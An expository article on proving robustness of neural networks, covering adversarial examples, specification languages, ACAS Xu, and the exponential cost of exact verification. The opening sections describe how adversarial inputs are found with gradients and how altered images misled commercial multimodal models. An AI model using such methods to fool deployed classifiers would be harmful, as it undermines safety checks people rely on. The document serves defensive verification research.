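# Formal robustness guarantees for neural networks: their limits, and what transparency and explanation add to verification

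## What a robustness guarantee is and why networks are called opaque

A robustness guarantee for a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network's output stays acceptable for every input in a stated region. Usually the region is one image and all slightly altered versions of it, and "acceptable" means that the network still assigns the same class. Engineers want such proofs for networks that help steer vehicles or diagnose patients, because a network that scores well on ordinary test data can still fail on inputs that differ from that data by amounts no human would notice. Neural network verification is the field that produces these proofs.

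A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns another list, such as one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network computes these scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In the networks that people verify, this function is most often ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. After that the weights stay fixed, and computing an output takes little more than addition, multiplication and comparison with zero.

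### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the problem that led to robustness guarantees in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a wrong class of their choosing. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

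Random noise rarely produces adversarial examples. One network that Szegedy and colleagues tested read handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 100 units. It made no errors on its training images when they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but directed changes averaging only 0.058 made it misclassify every image. They describe the failures as lying in "pockets" of the input space that a random sample almost never hits. They also found that many adversarial examples fool other networks, including networks trained on entirely separate data.

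Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like plain weighted sums, not because they are nonlinear, as researchers had first guessed. Suppose a sum has 1,000 inputs with weights of size 1, some positive and some negative. If each input with a positive weight rises by 0.01 and each input with a negative weight falls by 0.01, the sum rises by 10, although no single input has changed noticeably. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. The weakness is not limited to the small classifiers of that period. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2 with altered images. They built the images using public models because the weights of the commercial ones are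 secret.

### Why a failed attack is not a proof

Testing checks one input at a time, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, and there are far too many inputs to check them all. Even if each pixel of a 28 by 28 digit image can only stay the same or become one brightness level lighter or darker, there are 3^784 possible images, a number with 375 digits. An attack is a test that uses the network's gradients (the rates at which its scores change with each input) to search for the worst case. If it finds a misclassified input, the network is not robust there. If it finds none, either no such input exists or the search missed it, and the result alone doesn't show which.

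Researchers have repeatedly judged networks robust because a poor search found no adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, none of which came with a proof. Seven relied on making the gradients useless to an attacker. Standard attacks failed against these seven, but attacks that worked around the obstacle could still find adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, describe the years of defences and counter-attacks as a game of cat and mouse, in which the attacker needs only one opening that the defender missed.

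Even an honest attack-based score depends heavily on which images are tested. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) picked training images for which a reference network scored the top two classes almost equally, relabelled them with the runner-up class, and trained a new network on the altered data with a standard defence. They then searched for small changes to the relabelled images that would make the network predict the true label. With 1% of the training images relabelled, the search succeeded on 91.10% of those whose false label the network had learned. An ordinary attack with the same limit on the size of the change succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. The relabelled images are unusual by design, so the higher figure does not estimate the network's robustness on ordinary images, but it does show how far an average can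 be from the worst case. Jung and Szyller also note that one more adversarial example does not refute a reported score, which already allows for some failures, whereas a single failure inside a region declared proved refutes the proof.

### The property, and what a verifier does with it

Call the original input x and an altered input x′. Local robustness at x is the statement

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: class(x′) = class(x).

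Here whoever asks the question chooses the number ε (epsilon), and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The set of all x′ within distance ε of x is the perturbation region. The two most common distances are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so its region is a box in which every pixel may change by up to ε at once. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and its region is a ball. The same ε allows very different changes under the two distances. In a 784-pixel image, an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 2.8.

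The formula requires only that the predicted class stay constant, so a classifier that answered "cat" to everything would be locally robust at every input. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) therefore replaces class(x) on the right-hand side with the true label, so that the network must also be correct. Certified accuracy, the figure usually reported, also combines the two requirements. It is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have been proved robust at a given ε.

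Local robustness is one kind of specification, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines as a condition on the inputs paired with a condition on the outputs. A network satisfies the specification if every input that meets the input condition produces an output that meets the output condition. A counterexample is an input that meets the input condition but produces an output that violates the output condition. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to either prove that the network satisfies the specification or find a counterexample. If it does neither, it returns "undecided".

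A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answered "undecided" would be sound. The running time of a complete verifier can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. When a method establishes the property for a given input and region, the resulting statement is called a certificate. Some certificates are exact, and others hold only with a stated probability.

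Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius of an input as the largest ε at which its class cannot change. Proofs give lower bounds on this radius, and attacks give upper bounds. A certificate at ε = 0.02 shows that the radius is at least 0.02, and an adversarial example at distance 0.05 shows that it is less than 0.05. The radius could lie anywhere in that range until a better proof or attack narrows it.

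All of this fits into a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and it computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), m = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

(The two sums inside the ReLUs also form the first layer of a worked example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang.) Here m is a margin, the score of class A minus the score of class B, so the network predicts A whenever m is above 0. The allowed inputs fill a square, the L-infinity region of radius 1 around (0, 0). At the centre, both ReLUs return 0 and m = 2.5. At (0.5, 0.25), h1 is 0.75 and h2 is 0.25, so m = 1.5. The network passes both of these tests, but the property to prove is that m is above 0 on the whole square.

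### Three meanings of "opaque"

The small network's weights are public, a reader can follow what each part does, and the property can be stated exactly. Large trained networks usually lack at least one of these advantages, and people call them opaque, or "black boxes", no matter which one is missing. Distinguishing these cases is useful because each obstructs a different step of verification.

A company may offer its network only as a service, without releasing the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, internal activations and gradients. "Outside-the-box" access covers the surroundings: code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.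 A verifier computes with the weights, so outsiders usually cannot run one without them. The main exception is methods that query the network many times under random noise, but their certificates hold only with a stated probability and for a noise-averaged version of the network. The developer can still run a verifier in private, but everyone else has to take the result on trust.

The remedy is transparency, which means outsiders can access the weights, code, data, test records and proofs behind a system. Transparency has been declining among the largest developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of companies that build large general-purpose models, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index covers much more than weights, including how companies gather data and what happens after release, so a low score does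 not by itself mean verification is impossible.

Publishing a network's weights does not tell anyone what the network computes. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure, which students routinely program themselves, from the trained network, whose behaviour depends on factors too numerous and entangled to survey. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which says that a system is opaque to a particular person when that person does not know everything relevant about how it works. Zednik notes that developers can normally look up every weight, but that many people need to know something other than the weights.

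A proof about ordinary software can use the purpose a programmer gave each part. In a sorting routine, for example, the loop may be designed so that after k passes, the first k items are in order. The proof checks that this claim holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that at the end it implies the whole list is sorted. Larger programs are divided into functions, each with its own job, so a proof can deal with them one by one. A trained network has layers and units, but nobody chose a job for each unit, such as h1. Networks are simpler than ordinary programs in some respects, since they usually have no loops and perform a fixed number of simple operations. A verifier can also reach a correct result without understanding what the units do. But it has no useful intermediate claims to guide it, so it has to rely on calculation alone. This kind of opacity makes the search for a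 proof long, sometimes hopelessly so, but not impossible in principle.

Writers often confuse the terms "interpretability" and "explanation". Interpretability is an account of the mechanism inside a network, meaning which parts compute what. An explanation is an account of why the network gave one particular output, in terms a person can follow. A doctor may want an explanation of a single diagnosis without being interested in the mechanism.

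Researchers disagree about how much of a network's mechanism they can now read. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted from its long-term programme of fully understanding networks towards work of more immediate use for safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), by contrast, offers the working hypothesis that networks are far more legible than the field came to believe. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology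 Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch in response, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

Even if Cammarata's figure held up, it would be only a beginning for verification. Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on how much one counts a neuron's weak activations, and a proof has to count all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on many such small effects pushing the same way. Knowing a neuron's main function may suggest a useful intermediate claim, but someone must still prove that claim for every input in the region.

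A verifier needs a specification of correct behaviour, and for many tasks nobody can write one, even if the weights are public and researchers understand them completely. No formula defines which arrays of pixels show a stop sign. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate the difficulty with a dashboard photograph in which changing one pixel flips the network's answer from red light to green, and with a real road sign from Alaska that would puzzle a human driver. Local robustness is popular largely because it avoids this problem. It takes one image that a person has already labelled and requires only that the network give the same answer for nearby images, so it needs no definition of a stop sign. Transparency and interpretability can't supply the missing specification, because both concern what the network does, not what it ought to do.

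## Writing down the property to be proved

If P is the input condition of a specification and Q its output condition, the property to prove of a network f is

for all x: if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true.

Verifiers search for a counterexample to this statement, an x that makes P(x) true and Q(f(x)) false, or show that there is none (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

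In practice, then, whoever writes the specification describes the violation. For the small network in the previous section, the property to prove was that the margin m is above 0 on the whole square. In VNN-LIB, the standard language for such problems, the core of the file looks like this:

```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output M real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
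(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= M[0] 0.0))
```

The first four assertions describe the square. The last one requires a margin of 0 or less, the opposite of what the author wants to prove. If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", no input meets all five conditions, so the property holds. For an image classifier with ten classes, the last assertion becomes nine conditions joined by "or", each requiring a different wrong class to score at least as high as the right one.

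### A rule for aircraft

ACAS Xu is an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested *Reluplex*, an early complete verifier, on these networks.

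Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder (ρ, in feet); the intruder's direction (θ) and heading (ψ), both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading; and the speeds of the two aircraft (v_own and v_int, in feet per second). The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

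In words, the third of ten rules is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities, the input condition is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

and the output condition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a ψ of 3.10 or more means that the intruder is flying almost exactly the opposite way. Katz and colleagues proved the rule for all 42 networks to which they applied it. They left out the three that serve when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be correct then.

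The inequalities describe far fewer situations than the sentence does. At the speeds they require, two aircraft flying at each other cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. The proof does not apply to a head-on encounter at five miles or between slow aircraft. It also concerns only a single piece of advice. Proving that aircraft following the advice never collide would also require a model of how they move.

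A robustness property defined by an L-infinity ball around a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has the same form as the ACAS Xu property, a box of inputs and a condition on the scores, but with 150,528 inputs instead of five. Every side of the box is 2ε wide, measured in brightness, and the box must be centred on a photograph that somebody has labelled. The ACAS Xu box needs no labelled example; Cordeiro and colleagues report that the rules came from the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software.

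### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

The file for the small network follows version 2.0 of the language, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. Version 1.0 had no declarations, so variables whose names began with X were inputs and those whose names began with Y were outputs. A file could describe only one network, with one input and one output.

Many useful properties compare two runs of a network. Monotonicity, for example, means that a larger input never produces a smaller output. A violation consists of two inputs, x ≤ x′, with f(x) > f(x′), so the specification has to mention f twice. Under version 1.0, people merged two copies into one larger network before verifying it, so the file they verified was not the file they would deploy. In version 2.0, the author declares a second network and marks it "equal-to" the first, and the verifier can then reuse results from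 one copy for the other. A similar mark, "isomorphic-to", covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Authors can also declare several inputs and outputs and constrain values inside the network.

Some authors used stranger workarounds with version 1.0. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe one in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, their report on the field's annual contest. The proposers of one set of test problems wanted to bound a controller's output by a formula that depends on its input. The language could not relate outputs to inputs, so the proposers added connections to the network that carried the inputs through to the output.

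Version 2.0 also requires authors to state which type of number each variable holds. The type "real" in the example lets the verifier calculate as if the network used exact real numbers, although the deployed program will round. An author who writes "real" accepts that the proof may not hold for the deployed program, a risk that version 1.0 left unstated. Version 1.0 also lacked a formal grammar and a formal definition of what a file meant, and verifiers came to accept incompatible variants. Roy and colleagues supplied both and used Agda, a program for checking proofs, to confirm that they are consistent with each other. At the 2026 competition, every problem set in the main track came with a 2.0 version, though tools used the 1.0 files when the 2.0 files contained constructs they did not support.

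### Why an epsilon-ball is a stand-in

A better specification language does not help anyone decide what to specify. Engineers can write the ACAS Xu rule before a network is trained because "1,500 feet away, dead ahead" describes a physical situation, and they know which advice would be wrong in it. A single pixel value also has a known meaning, but nobody can write the inequalities that define "contains a pedestrian" or "contains a stop sign". For a general-purpose AI system, nobody can write down the acceptable outputs either. Ideally, the input region would contain the inputs that the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so specifiers approximate it with small regions around the images in a dataset.

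The approximation works only if every image within ε of the original shows the same thing, and that cannot be true around every image. Suppose a classifier were robust at every possible image with ε = 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a photograph of a cat can be turned into one of a dog in ten equal steps, none of which changes any pixel by more than 0.1. The classifier would have to keep the same class at every step, so it would label the dog "cat". The same argument holds for a smaller ε, with more steps. A classifier that is robust at every input therefore gives every input the same class. Any useful classifier has decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes, and it cannot be robust at inputs closer than ε to one of them.

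Researchers have stated robustness properties that cover all inputs but still allow decision boundaries. Katz and colleagues required that each class's score differ by no more than a set amount between two close inputs, so that one class can gradually overtake another. They could prove this only for small networks, partly because the specification includes two copies of the network. Another version, which Cordeiro and colleagues call confidence-based robustness, allows the class to change only near a decision boundary.

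Even a ball around a clear, correctly labelled image can contain images that ought to get a different label. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often a verifier reports such images as counterexamples. They ran a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on classifiers of handwritten digits and of small colour photographs, and examined the counterexamples it found. In one, the altered image of a 0 looked like a 6, and the network classified it as a 6. This violates the specification, but a person would accept the network's answer.

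People could not check thousands of images by hand, so Afzal and colleagues used a group of other classifiers in place of a human expert, with nine for digits and thirteen for photographs. They counted a label as reasonable if about 30% of the group assigned it. By this test, the labels were reasonable for 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) for one digit network at ε = 0.03, and for 12 of 615 (2.0%) for one photograph network. They then checked the same counterexamples by eye and accepted more of the labels, 79 of the 695 for digits (about 11%, though the paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its own counts) and 35 of the 615 for photographs. The classifier test had missed more than half of the digits that a person would accept.

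Most of the reported violations were therefore real errors. The share of false alarms also depends on ε and on the network, so these percentages do not carry over to other values of ε or other networks. When Afzal and colleagues loosened the output condition to allow any label that the group had given the original image, false alarms for the same digit network fell to about 3%, and the number of images proved robust rose from 294 to 307. They did not look for the opposite error, in which a verifier proves that a network keeps an answer other than 6 throughout a ball that contains a convincing 6. The certificate is then mathematically correct, but it proves that the network misclassifies that 6.

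### Regions closer to real changes

Brightness changes of up to ε in every pixel also poorly describe how an image changes when a camera moves. MetaRoom, one of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe, concerns an indoor camera that moves slightly or turns. It uses dense clouds of three-dimensional points to compute the image a camera would take from any position. For a small range of movement, it computes the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches and gives these bounds to the verifier. A proof then covers every camera position in the range, as long as the point cloud matches the real room.

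The ranges are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres of movement (a fraction of the width of a human hair) or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A camera on a moving robot shakes by far more than that. The box also contains many images that no camera position produces, because it lets all 5,376 pixel values vary independently, while the camera moves in only one way at a time. The verifier has to prove the property for these images too, and their number grows as the movement gets larger.

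Nobody has a formula for fog or for slanted handwriting, so Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) had a second neural network learn such changes from examples in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. This generator G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and returns an altered image. The region is everything it can produce from small z:

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

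where μ and σ are further learned functions that set the typical change for each image and its spread. Joining the generator to the classifier gives one larger network whose input is z, and the verifier then has an ordinary ball to work on, only in z instead of in pixels.

For each kind of change, Wu and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images and gave the verifier 20 minutes per image. For slanted digits, it certified 76 at δ = 0.1, 4 at δ = 0.2 and none at δ = 0.5. For fog on photographs, it certified 84, 64 and 11 at the same values of δ. An image without a certificate may have a counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time. The number δ has no physical unit because σ(x) rescales it for each image, so δ = 0.1 does not correspond to a fixed slant in degrees.

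These certificates cover only the generator's images, not real fog. A theorem shows that, under favourable training conditions, the generator can, with high probability, come close to a real altered image. But the real image may still lie outside the certified region, and an adversarial example may be just as close. Wu and colleagues state that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, and want people to check its images. Three years later, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still lists that human check as future work.

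Language raises a different difficulty because text can't be changed by a small numerical amount, such as 1%. The safeNLP problems in the competition use a method from *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024). One of the two tasks is to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other concerns medical questions. A language model called Sentence-BERT first converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place sentences with similar meanings near each other. A small network then classifies the embedding. To build a region, the researchers take a sentence, introduce typos, change words and have another language model rephrase it, then draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting embeddings. In safeNLP the box has 30 dimensions.

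A proof shows that the small network assigns the intended class to every point in the box. How much this guarantees about sentences depends on the embedding. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, and a new rewording can land outside every verified box. Casadio and colleagues found that shrinking a region makes it easier to verify but leaves fewer unseen sentences inside it. Boxes drawn around rewordings were easier to verify than plain ε-balls and contained more unseen sentences. A sentence with a different meaning can also land inside a box. When asked to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, a language model produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence falls inside the verified box, the network provably misclassifies it.

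### Choosing a region and noticing a bad choice

A specifier has to choose what to build the region around, how large to make it, whether to draw it in pixels, embeddings or a generator's z, and how strict to make the output condition. If the property is too strict, the verifier usually reports a counterexample, which a person can then examine. The second ACAS Xu rule was that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was eventually judged acceptable because the networks lean strongly towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the fault was in the rule. A counterexample to the eighth rule, by contrast, exposed an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the remedy was to retrain the network. The verifier's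 output looks the same in both cases, so someone who knew the system had to tell them apart. With a learned generator, that person also has to judge whether the picture is plausible.

A specification that is too weak is harder to notice, because the verifier returns a proof. The specifier has to look for the weakness separately, for instance by converting a radius into micrometres or, as Casadio and colleagues do, by making new rewordings of a sentence and counting how many fall inside the verified boxes. It also helps to compare the inequalities with the sentence they are supposed to express. In ACAS Xu, angles run from −π to π, so the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 in the third rule covers intruders up to 2.4 degrees off a head-on course, but only to one side. An intruder with ψ = −3.12 is flying at the aircraft just as directly as one with ψ = 3.12, but it lies outside the box, so a verifier checking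 that rule will not report a violation there.

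## Exact verification and why it takes exponential time

A complete verifier must determine whether any input in the region violates the specification, however few such inputs there are. It can do this exactly for a ReLU network because each ReLU behaves in one of only two ways. If z is the weighted sum entering a ReLU and h is its output, then either z ≥ 0 and h = z (the ReLU is active), or z ≤ 0 and h = 0 (it is inactive). Everything else in the network is linear, meaning it only multiplies by constants and adds.

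Fixing one of the two cases for every ReLU turns the region, the layers and the violation into linear equations and inequalities. Checking whether any input satisfies them is then a linear program, which computers routinely solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a network with no ReLUs is just as easy to verify. Verification becomes difficult because a network with n ReLUs has 2^n combinations of cases, and for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network that number has 91 digits.

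### Turning the choices into a search

Mixed-integer programming is an established technique for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. To use it here, one adds a variable a for each ReLU and requires a to be 0 or 1. If z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, these inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

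With a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. With a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. Existing optimisation software can then search over the values of a. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) presents a complete verifier built this way.

*Reluplex* appeared the same year, when dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. It instead extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs that starts from a trial assignment and repairs violated bounds one at a time. Reluplex stores z and h as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and repairs that violation as it would a violated bound. It splits the problem into the active and inactive cases only when it has to. On the ACAS Xu networks, the deepest chain of splits stayed well below 300, so the program never had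 to decide many of the ReLUs.

Today's leading verifiers use branch and bound. A fast, incomplete method computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is above 0, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU, splits the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive, and computes a bound for each. It keeps splitting the cases that remain unproved. If none remain, the property holds, because the cases together cover every input. If every ReLU in some case is fixed and the margin can still fall below 0 there, the property is false. Most verifiers also run ordinary attacks, because a single counterexample ends the search.

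### The small network, solved

The small network from the first section has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and m = 2.5 − h1 − h2. The property to verify is that m > 0 whenever x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. The fast method gives the bound h1 + h2 ≤ 3 on the whole square (the next section explains how such bounds are derived). This bound guarantees only that m ≥ −0.5, which is too weak to prove the property, so the verifier splits on the first ReLU.

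If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0. Since x1 − x2 never exceeds 2 on the square, h2 is at most 2, so m is at least 0.5 and this half needs no more work.

If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2, but the second ReLU can still be active or inactive. The fast method again gives only h1 + h2 ≤ 3, so the verifier splits this half further by the sign of x1 − x2. Where x1 − x2 ≤ 0, h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 2. Where x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the sum h1 + h2 is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is also at most 2.

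So m is at least 0.5 everywhere on the square, and the property holds. The bound is exact, because m equals 0.5 at (1, 1). Two ReLUs give four combinations, but this proof needed only three cases, because the bound for x1 + x2 ≤ 0 covered two combinations at once. On larger networks, a good bound early in the search can rule out an enormous number of combinations.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* lists search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five image classifiers. It also describes a way to compute fewer bounds. Because each further split nearly always improves the bound, a verifier can fix several ReLUs at once and, if the proof succeeds, go back to find the point at which it first worked. This cut the average time on 500 problems by 17% to 30%. Graphics processors give a larger gain. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the software behind α,β-CROWN can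 compute bounds for up to hundreds of thousands of subproblems in one pass, although the processor's memory then becomes a limit.

### Why some queries take seconds and others hours

A ReLU is stable on a region if it is active for every input there or inactive for every one. Only unstable ReLUs can require a split. Both ReLUs of the small network are unstable on the full square. But on a square of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.25), x1 + x2 stays between 0.55 and 0.95 and x1 − x2 stays between 0.05 and 0.45, so both ReLUs are always active and the verifier needs no splits.

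The number of unstable ReLUs therefore predicts difficulty better than the size of the network. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) suggests that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 that are all unstable. Even networks with similar layers can differ in this number. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), a classifier of small colour photographs had far more unstable ReLUs than similarly built classifiers of digits and traffic signs, and splitting on a single unstable ReLU improved its bounds only a little.

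Larger regions make more ReLUs unstable. In *Reluplex*, proving robustness around one ACAS Xu input took 6 seconds at ε = 0.01, about 22 minutes at ε = 0.05 and about four hours at ε = 0.1. Counterexamples can be much quicker to find than proofs. At another input, the program found a counterexample at ε = 0.05 in 24 seconds but took 609 seconds to prove there was none at ε = 0.025.

### A logic puzzle written as a network

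Nobody has found a method that avoids exponential growth on every network, and there is strong reason to expect that none exists. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has a counterexample to a specification is NP-complete. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every question in NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete questions, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

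The evidence for a "yes" is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out a gap in this argument. Inputs are real numbers, and one with too many digits would take too long to check. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), closes the gap by limiting the number of digits needed. Another way to close it is to use as evidence a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive, and then find the input with a linear program.

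The harder half of the proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. Its input is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The proof turns any such list into a network that has a counterexample exactly when such a choice exists.

Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

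1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

The clause is false only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. In that case c − a − b is 1 and the expression is 0. For every other choice of zeros and ones, c − a − b is 0 or less and the expression is 1. Other clauses work the same way. The network adds the expressions for all k clauses, so the sum reaches k only when every clause is true.

Fractions would ruin this construction. If every input is 0.5, then every three-part clause gives 1, even if the list has no solution. So for each input x the network also computes

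x − ReLU(2x − 1).

This equals x when x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x when x is larger. Between 0 and 1, it is therefore 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The network adds these terms into a second output. The specification treats an input as a violation if the first output is at least k and the second is at most 0. Any violation consists of zeros and ones and makes every clause true, and any solution of the puzzle is a violation. A fast complete verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT fast. (The original proof allows inputs very close to 0 or 1 instead of using this second formula, but follows the same plan.)

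Verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer, and the two papers on reachability show that it remains hard under tight restrictions on the weights. A counterexample is always short, but a proof that none exists may have to list exponentially many cases, and no known form of proof is always short.

### What the hardness result says about trained networks

The theorem means that, if P ≠ NP, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some networks. Those networks may not resemble ones that people train, and some 3-SAT networks may still be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results on 100 networks from the SAT ReLU problem set of the 2026 verification competition, built from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100, with a limit of about 100 seconds each.

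The construction also shows that verification can be hard even when we know what every unit in a network does. Each unit in the 3-SAT network either checks a clause or keeps a variable from taking fractional values, yet if P ≠ NP, no method can verify every such network in polynomial time. Understanding a network can help a verifier only if it reveals a way to shorten the search.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) showed that adding a little random noise to every weight does not remove the worst case. If hard networks depended on exact coincidences among their weights, the randomness of training would destroy those coincidences. A similar idea explains why the simplex algorithm is usually fast although its worst case is exponential.

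The proof uses a stronger fact about 3-SAT. It is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) even to distinguish lists whose clauses can all be true together from lists in which at most nine tenths can. For a list of k clauses, Soltanalian built a network whose largest output is k/3 if all the clauses can be true together and at most 0.9·k/3 if at most nine tenths can. Even estimating a network's largest output to within a few per cent is therefore NP-hard. The gap between the two values grows with k, so adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to weights between −1 and 1 changes the answer with probability at most e^(−k/8). If a complete verifier ran in polynomial expected time on every network after such noise, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few researchers believe. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical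 trained networks are hard to verify.

Verification time also depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a line in the input plane. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than the 2^100 combinations of active and inactive units, so a verifier can examine every piece. With d inputs and n units in a single hidden layer, the number of pieces grows roughly as n^d. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that such enumeration is essentially the best possible method for deciding whether the output is ever positive, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Exact methods may therefore be feasible for a controller with a few inputs even where they are infeasible for an image with thousands of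 pixels.

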